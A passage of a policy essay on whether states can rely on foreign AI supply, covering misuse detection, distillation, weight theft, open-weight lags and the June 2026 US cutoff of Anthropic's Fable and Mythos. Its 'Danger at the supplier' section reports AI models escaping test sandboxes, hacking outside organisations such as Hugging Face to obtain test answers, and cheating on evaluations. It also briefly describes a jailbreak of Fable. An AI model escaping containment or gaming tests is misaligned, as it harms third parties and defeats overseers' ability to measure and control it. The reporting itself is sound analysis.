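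Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some idea of what these powers achieve. It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, influence campaigns, surveillance of dissidents and misuse in biology. Each time, Anthropic also strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, passed information to the authorities and other companies.

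In several cases the damage had already begun. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used Claude to help extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Identity checks didn't always help either, as when a criminal stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Until someone noticed, the requests would have appeared to come from a paying customer.

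Anthropic found no such misuse of Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, apart from one case of distillation. It credits their stronger safeguards with greatly reducing how much they help with cyberattacks. That may be right, but Fable was on sale for less than three months of the period and cost more than the older models. Anthropic can also count only the misuse it detected. The findings are encouraging but don't show that the safeguards hold. The American order of June 2026 arose from a dispute about Fable's safeguards.

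A provider can also limit its most dangerous models to people it has vetted, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), OpenAI likewise offered "trusted access" to verified cybersecurity defenders. Such limits keep a powerful hacking tool away from most criminals, but also from most of the world's defenders.

These controls work only if the provider uses them. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber work without refusing and that its safeguards didn't block it. Keeping such a model on central servers would have done little to prevent misuse until its owner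 added better safeguards.

This kind of control is hard to apply to governments. A ministry may insist on hardware that hides its files from the provider, which would prevent the provider from checking requests for misuse. The government may itself be misusing the model, and searching foreign software for weaknesses looks much like searching its own. The provider's last resort is to close the account, but a supply guarantee would have to restrict that option to be meaningful, so making the supply more dependable weakens the control.

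### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers, and trains a new model to give similar ones. In the simplest version, training adjusts the new model's weights to make the recorded answers more probable. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over all recorded pairs, where p is the probability the new model assigns to the answer.

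Training on the recorded answers saves part of the original training effort, because good answers are expensive to find. A developer that teaches a model to program by trial and error pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful ones, and for the tests that tell them apart. Whoever distils the finished model can skip much of that search. They can also use the finished model to grade the new model's attempts or write practice tasks for it.

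Reactor fuel similarly contains most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. A formula gives that share, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much of a model's training its answers contain. A large technology company could easily afford the answers, though. At $40 per million tokens, the current price of Fable 5.2, 150 million answers averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost about $6 million.

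American developers made several accusations of large-scale distillation in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September the company accused seven, and ThePrint reported that they included Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

| Developer accused by Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude | Published |
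|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, between May and July 2026 | September 2026 |

The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was about nine times as large as the first three campaigns combined. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 800 per account. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that US agencies issued an advisory on 8 September accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, and that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of the month.

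China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) report that a spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. When Chen and Zhang (2026) covered an earlier accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

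The ministry's argument doesn't answer the accusation that these companies broke Anthropic's terms and used false accounts to distill its models. Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and Anthropic agrees that it is a legitimate way to make smaller versions of one's own models. Anthropic says it traced the false accounts through network addresses and other technical records, in some cases to particular researchers.

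### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Anthropic claims that Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It gives no measurement of this, and it has an interest in the claim being believed because it competes with these companies and wants tight chip export controls. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the agencies' advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. When the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with Anthropic's technology, researchers quoted in Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* objected that there was no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

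The accused companies' behaviour is better evidence that the answers are useful. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A company would be unlikely to do this if the data were worthless, but we can't tell from this whether the data saved MiniMax a few weeks of work or a year.

Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The two government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the code that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It did better than an earlier Chinese open-weight model but far worse than the leading American models, which averaged about 76%. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a provider that refuses hacking requests leaves fewer good answers to copy. If so, refusals protect against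 distillation as well as direct misuse, but only until a rival finds another way to train the skill.

Anthropic now looks for patterns that distinguish distillation from ordinary use, such as enormous numbers of similar prompts aimed at one ability. It also shares technical indicators with other companies and is trying to make its models' answers less useful for training. The accused companies had already used resellers to get around its ban on sales to China. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them.

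These defences could cause trouble for a state that relied on remote access. A tax office that used a model to check a million forms would send huge numbers of repetitive requests, as a distillation campaign does. The provider would need to tell the two apart to avoid cutting off the tax office by mistake.

Most of the countries that a supply bargain is meant for would find distillation hard, because it takes a capable model to start from, experienced staff and many advanced chips. Distillation therefore mainly helps those who could already come close to the frontier on their own. But if one of them publishes the weights of its new model, everyone else gets the model too.

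### Theft of the weights

Stealing the weights would give a thief the whole model, including any abilities that the provider's safeguards kept from customers. The file is large but manageable. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, which would take about three hours to copy at one gigabit per second. In one of Anthropic's misuse cases, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, though an AI developer should guard its weights much better than that provider guarded its data.

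*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The report concludes that reaching the highest level will take much more investment over several years. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and preparing for dishonest insiders.

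*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes a security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025. Its more than 100 controls include a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. At ten megabits per second, a thief would need about 13 days to copy a 1.4-terabyte file, giving the company much longer to notice. The standard aimed to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most capable states, so a determined government might still have been able to steal a frontier model.

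Storing the weights in fewer places conflicts with what many customers want. A locked copy in each country would help a state keep its data at home and might keep the service running through a dispute, but each site would also have its own staff, contractors and government, any of which might try to take the weights. Abdul Qadeer Khan got Urenco's centrifuge designs through a subcontractor, and a model's weights are easier to carry away than those designs and much easier to use.

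### How long before others catch up?

No amount of security at the leading companies prevents another developer from reaching the same abilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long this took. For each major open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a broad index of AI ability, then counted the days from that model's release to the publication of the open weights.

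Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days as of 3 December, is higher only because it includes the 29 days after release. The 64-day figure matters more to a defender because it is how long abilities at this level were available only from closed models.

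Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. The analysis focuses on the period since early 2025, which suggests it was published too early to include the latest Kimi models, so I would not apply its figures directly to them.

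The comparison also starts from public releases, although the leading companies have usually had an ability for some time before they sell it.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open models can trail closed ones by less in a dangerous skill than they do on average. Moonshot found that its model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, although that was not the aim. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later trial-and-error training. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

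Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, and each model had three attempts at every task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
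| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, but it kept about five sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the skill needed to attack software evidently comes with learning to program.

Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Staying behind public closed models is a sensible rule for a developer that intends to publish anyway, but it works only if other developers follow it. Ruberry reports that in September Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. If so, an open-weight developer matched a restricted model within six months of Anthropic first giving it to selected defenders.

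### What a few months buy a defender

A lag helps defenders only if they can use it to repair their systems. Suppose they need 120 days: 30 to search their software with a new model, 30 to write and test the repairs, and 60 for most users to install them. If the company gives them early access, they can start 60 days before the model's public release. The table shows how much time they would have left when an open-weight model caught up.

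| Lag after public release | No early access | 60 days' early access |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 56 days too late | 4 days to spare |
| 95 days (Kimi K3) | 25 days too late | 35 days to spare |
| 120 days (about Epoch AI's average) | Just in time | 60 days to spare |
| 270 days (the lag on private tests) | 150 days to spare | 210 days to spare |

The 120 days are only an illustration, and a browser maker can move much faster than a hospital with old equipment. But the calculation suggests that early access can matter as much as the lag itself. If a country's defenders can't use the new model, the lag only delays when its attackers improve.

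Repairs can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The model didn't have to discover the flaws, so a lead in finding them would not have helped defenders, who also need to deliver repairs quickly.

A delay of a few months helps less against other dangers. Governments might use the time to warn laboratories about a new biological risk, but they could not build a vaccine factory or pass and enforce a new law. Governments had four years to negotiate before the Soviet Union matched the first American atomic bomb, and they still failed to agree on the Baruch Plan.

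### Danger at the supplier

Keeping the weights central does not protect against dangers that begin at the company holding them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks and had lowered their safeguards for the test.

*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, says the models carried out the July attack to get the answers to their own test. No customer had asked for the attack, and the weights had not been stolen. The paper also cites an earlier warning. In June, METR, an independent evaluator, reported that one of the same models cheated so much on tests that METR could not reliably measure its abilities. After the July attack, Anthropic checked its own cyber tests and found three cases in which its models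 had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed and had broken into outside organisations.

Publishing weights would not solve this problem. Kimi K3 also left its test environment and found the answers to a cybersecurity test online, though Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that it didn't try to hack into anything. Once a model's weights are public, its safety depends on how carefully each user contains it. If the weights stay central, governments at least know which companies to inspect.

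Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access to a frontier model gives a country no say in how the developer trains it, who oversees it, or how fast development goes. A country that gives up training its own models still bears some of the risk if the supplier loses control of one. This is a good objection to treating access alone as a complete bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons, which are mostly the customers for fuel. An AI agreement that inspected only customers would have missed the failures of July 2026, which happened at the suppliers.

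They propose that middle-sized countries pool chips, energy, data and researchers to train frontier models together. Members would get guaranteed access to the models and a say in how the partnership trained and tested them. New methods let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most attractive of these methods at the largest scale. Europe also has only about a tenth of the United States' computing power for AI.

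The partnership would have no control over American or Chinese companies, so its members would still be exposed to accidents at those companies. It would also add another developer that could lose control of a model or have its weights stolen. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that such a project would not automatically put safety first. For a country worried mainly about accidents, a right to have independent inspectors examine the existing suppliers would address the danger more directly and cost far less than training a rival model.

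## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to AI models in June 2026?

If a model stays on the supplier's servers, its foreign users depend on the supplier's government for access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

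### From launch to shutdown

Until the cutoff, foreign access had been widening. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would let more organisations, some of them European, use Mythos to find flaws in their software. The company planned to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the European Union also negotiated access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, in early June.

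*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the White House issued an executive order on AI the same day. The order asked developers to voluntarily let the US government examine their most advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* reports that it explicitly avoided a licensing regime. Ten days later, the government imposed a licensing requirement on a single company.

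On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Britain's AI Security Institute and other bodies had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

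Unlike its customers, Anthropic had some warning. An administration official told Axios that the government sent the letter only after trying and failing to persuade the company to pause the release.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found they could get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The official told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

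Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing special. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic said every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence.

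Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it wanted its models back on sale. If the results were right, the order kept very little hacking ability from anyone, because an attacker could have used Kimi K2.7 instead. The government had a better argument for general caution. Fable has much the same abilities as Mythos underneath its safeguards, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

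Even so, a ban on foreigners was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use the same prompt. The ban also stopped foreign defenders from using the models to repair their systems. If the government wanted time to repair its own systems, that was a stronger reason to delay the release for everyone, as it had first asked Anthropic to do, than to ban foreigners.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It warned that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

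### How the controls came off

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter. It let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, but it did not mention Fable. The partners were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the talks with Anthropic had made "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

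The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that this followed a set of security commitments from Anthropic. The company published four:

- It will give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release.
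- It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The product was therefore slightly more restrictive than before when foreign customers regained access.

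All four commitments were made to the US government. None included notice, a hearing or continued service for foreign customers if the government cut off access again. Axios reports that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

### Is using a model from abroad an export?

American export law covers goods, software and technology, where "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

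*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two new claims in the order: that an AI model is itself a controlled item, and that using a model through an API counts as a "release" of that item. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights but not models as such, and the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it.

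The second claim matters more for access without weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had issued opinions that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the source code or underlying technology. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website when it sent the letter. Under them, a foreign ministry could use a model on an American server without a licence, because the model never leaves the server.

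Mayer Brown suggests that the government's actual concern may have been dangerous outputs. That concern would be easier to defend, since working code for a cyberattack does reach the foreign user. But the order required a licence for all use of Fable, including harmless uses such as translating a letter.

The order cited two legal powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for that fear, but says the department had never used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner.

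Congress was already considering a bill to extend export controls to items that foreigners use through the cloud. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the Senate in December 2025. The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026). The bill was still pending on 25 June, while the order was in force, according to FDD Action's endorsement of it, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

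Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Congress thought the department lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to settle doubt about existing law. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access. The bill's supporters were also mainly worried about China renting advanced chips that it could not buy, not about Britain or Canada using a chatbot.

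A court might have settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June an American company, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its product on Fable and employed developers in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond the export control law. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it also argued that no existing export category covered access to a model in the cloud.

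Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on the argument. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who said every company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but neither the lawsuit nor the lifting of the controls limited the department's power. A short cutoff is hard to challenge in court because it may end before a judge can decide the case.

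The department went further in November 2026, when it issued a regulation restricting China's remote use of advanced computing, according to *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026). This is probably the interim rule on AI chips that *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) covered two days earlier. Because the rule is about China's use of computing power, it doesn't settle whether an ally needs a licence to use a finished model. But it makes the old opinions look like weaker protection for foreign customers than they did at the start of the year.

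### China's draft rules

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export.

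The draft is close to the older American position, under which export law applies only when a model leaves the country. A foreign company could use a restricted Chinese model on servers in China without an export licence, but the developer would need one to install the model in the customer's country.

Exempting API use is convenient for ordinary customers but less helpful to a state that wants protection from a cutoff. A local installation is harder for the supplier to switch off, but it would need a Chinese license. The exemption also does not guarantee API access, since a government has other ways to make a company close an account. A state worried about both the United States and China would be safest with Chinese weights that are already public, because neither government can recall them.

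The rules may still change. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

### What allies asked for

Britain had lost access to a model that its AI institute had helped to test, and it reportedly tried to get an exemption over the first weekend. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cites a Telegraph report in which a source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one. This rests on an anonymous source, but Britain clearly got no separate exemption before the controls ended.

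The same article says that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly lost it. Some may have been inconvenienced, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so probably few depended on it.

The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies that includes the United States, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources who described talks about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Some delegates raised the idea with Lutnick over dinner.

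French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress on broadening access in the coming weeks. He argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. But the G7 leaders did not create an access scheme in their joint statement. They asked officials and regulators to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

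The US government exempted some "trusted partners" nine days later, but they were all American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The allies had hoped that trust would get them access before the general ban ended, but they got Fable back at the same time as everyone else.

Access to Mythos took longer. The EU had been offered the model in early June, but lifting the controls did not immediately give it access. On 1 July a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access. In the meantime, the EU had access to a cybersecurity version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

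Security experts also called for an end to the ban in an open letter. The Next Web counted more than 80 signers, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, while the German Marshall Fund reports more than 100 American and allied experts. The signers argued that the order made it harder to find and repair software flaws, and that Anthropic's models were only a modest advance on rivals, including a freely available Chinese model. Their argument supported Anthropic's view of the jailbreak, and many of them worked for companies with no obvious reason to protect Anthropic.

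### What allies funded or signed

Some governments used the cutoff to argue for building their own AI, but much of the work they cited had begun earlier. Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and the European Commission had announced plans for "gigafactories", very large computing centres meant to reduce Europe's dependence on others. By November the Commission planned seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

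RUSI describes a new industry plan by BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, though announcing a model is much easier than training one. The cutoff probably strengthened the political case for such projects, but some of them predate it.

The European Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI is more plausibly a response to the cutoff. According to the German Marshall Fund, the plan aims to create structured ways of getting secure access to advanced AI and to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models. The Commission would still need agreement from the companies that hold the models and, after June, from the US government.

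European governments also moved closer to the United States. In late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European countries joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things that AI needs. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and build around it where they couldn't.

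Allied access was no more secure in the autumn. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A foreign government that relies on a company's goodwill can lose access through the company's own decision, without any American order.

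On 30 November a British MP asked whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's pause in releasing its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the American government halt AI development on safety grounds. The reply, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), said that the two countries talk regularly about AI, that G7 foreign ministers had discussed its risks in November, and that Britain would put AI safety at the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20. The reply did not mention any agreement guaranteeing British access to American models.

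### Compared with the fuel cutoffs

The nuclear disputes moved much more slowly. The table sets the June order beside two of them.

| | Canadian uranium embargo, 1977 | American fuel for Tarapur in India, from 1978 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to customers | Two years, after an extension | A new law with a grace period | None |
| First effect | Customers drew on their stocks | Late shipments | Loss of service the same evening |
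| Duration | About a year | No full resumption; France eventually took over | 18 days |
| Alternatives | Stocks and other sellers | Another supplier, after long talks | Older and rival models, available at once |
| Stated cause | Customers' safeguards | India's safeguards | A way around the model's own safeguards |

The AI cutoff was faster than the nuclear ones, but much shorter and easier to work around. A programmer who lost Fable on Friday evening could switch to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, with somewhat worse results. A power company can't switch reactor fuel that quickly, but it usually has enough fuel in stock to give it time to switch.

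The cause of the cutoff should worry allied governments more than its speed, because good conduct by the customer gives little protection against a cutoff of this kind. Canada's customers could end its embargo by accepting new conditions, and they eventually accepted some. Britain and France could do nothing to qualify for access in June 2026, because the complaint was about an American company's safeguards. The nearest nuclear parallel is the conditional contracts of 1974, which made foreign customers' fuel depend on an American ruling about plutonium.

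The case shows that the American government is willing to cut off close allies without notice and that a supplier will comply within hours, but one case isn't enough to predict how often this will happen. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, and that may have made it quicker to act. But the concern went beyond Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners in late June at the government's request.

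The case is also a poor test of how much a cutoff would hurt, because Fable was three days old and the models it had replaced were still running. An 18-day cutoff could do far more damage if it covered every model from a supplier and a country had spent years building its tax and health systems around them.

It is also unclear what ended the controls. Allies complained, security experts objected, a customer sued and Anthropic made commitments, all within three weeks. But an official had told Axios on the first day that the lockdown might be needed for only a few weeks, so the government may have ended it about when it had planned to.

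Pressure from American customers was probably important in ending the order, since they lost access to the models too. They lost it only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If suppliers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could leave Americans connected, and the government would face less domestic pressure to end it quickly.

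## What would an AI supply guarantee have to promise for states to rely on it?

A state that gives up training frontier models is betting that its access to someone else's will last. How reliable that access needs to be depends on what the state would lose in a cutoff and what its own models would have been worth. A simple rule connects these. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Giving up pays if

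r·A − (1 − r)·L ≥ O − C

Here r is the chance that supply holds, A is the value of access, L is the loss from a cutoff, O is the value of the state's own capability, and C is the cost of that capability. Solving for r gives the least reliable supply that the state should accept:

r ≥ (O − C + L) / (A + L)

| Case | A | L | O | C | Lowest acceptable r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 200 | 90 | 40 | 0.83 |
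| With a fallback | 100 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 0.67 |
| With more valuable models of its own | 100 | 200 | 140 | 40 | 1.00 |

In the starting case, the state can accept a one-in-six chance of a cutoff. With a fallback, such as a weaker model already running on its own computers, it can accept one in three. But if its own models would be worth 140, they would leave 100 after costs, exactly what access is worth. The state would then accept no risk of a cutoff, even with a fallback, because it could get the same value from its own models without that risk.

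The chance r covers the whole period of dependence, so small yearly risks add up. If the risk of a cutoff is the same every year, an r of 0.83 over ten years allows a yearly risk of about 1.8%, and an r of 0.67 allows about 4%. The rule also treats a cutoff as total and permanent. The 18-day suspension of June 2026 harmed foreign users far less than a permanent cutoff would, and one such case is not enough to estimate r for the United States.

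L and C can also change after a state signs. A ministry that has used a foreign model for ten years has more to lose than it did at the start, and the engineers who might have built an alternative have taken other jobs. If C rises from 40 to 90 while L stays at 200, the state should accept an r of 0.67, although it would have required 0.83 before signing. A supplier can therefore become less reliable without losing its customer.

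Proposals for sharing AI differ in who can switch the supply off and who judges whether a state qualifies. They also differ in what the state gives up, how others verify this, and what the state still has after a cutoff.

### Sharing resources, access or money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that leading AI states and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and some of the profits. The paper is mostly about poorer countries. The options differ in how much a recipient keeps after a dispute with the supplier. Trained staff, datasets and money already paid stay in the country, and physical chips usually do too. Cloud computing credits and API access stop when the supplier withdraws them.

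Dennis and colleagues see a provider's ability to adjust or withdraw access as needed as an advantage of cloud computing. This makes giving less risky for the provider but leaves the recipient more exposed to losing access. Money is the most flexible gift, since a state can spend it with another supplier, but a promise of future money may also be unreliable. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid.

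They also describe two ways sharing could become coercive. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could offer generous access, wait until other countries' economies and public services depended on it, and threaten to withdraw it. The second danger is the rise in L after signing, which good initial terms don't protect against.

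Dennis and colleagues want intended recipients to help design any scheme and its promises to come with credible assurances, but they don't say what those assurances would be. The proposals for contracts, international bodies and chip agreements are more specific.

### Contracts with the supplier

Leicht thinks ordinary API accounts and subscriptions are a poor way for a country to obtain something it depends on. AI companies still change their prices and models often, and a customer can seldom enforce the conditions of access. He wants governments to negotiate long-term framework agreements with the main developers. These would cover the government's own supply and set guarantees for the contracts that private companies then sign. OpenAI already makes deals with countries, but most are too limited to supply a whole economy. Leicht thinks a technology agreement between Britain and the United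 States came closest to what he wants, but it has stalled.

Such a contract could protect well against price rises, the mildest of Leicht's three risks. It could partly protect against a squeeze on supply, for example by reserving a stated amount of computing each day so that the customer would notice a shortfall. But an exporter can always claim a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. A contract with a company gives least protection against a complete cutoff, because the company has to obey its own government. Anthropic switched off its two newest models within hours of the American order. The supplier's government would have to sign too to cover this risk, as it does under Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance.

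A contract like this doesn't require the customer to renounce anything, so nobody needs to inspect the customer. The supplier's government may still hope that easy access will make customers less interested in building their own models. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to support access to AI applications partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The fuel bank's sponsors settled for a similar hope in 2010, after dropping the demand that customers renounce enrichment.

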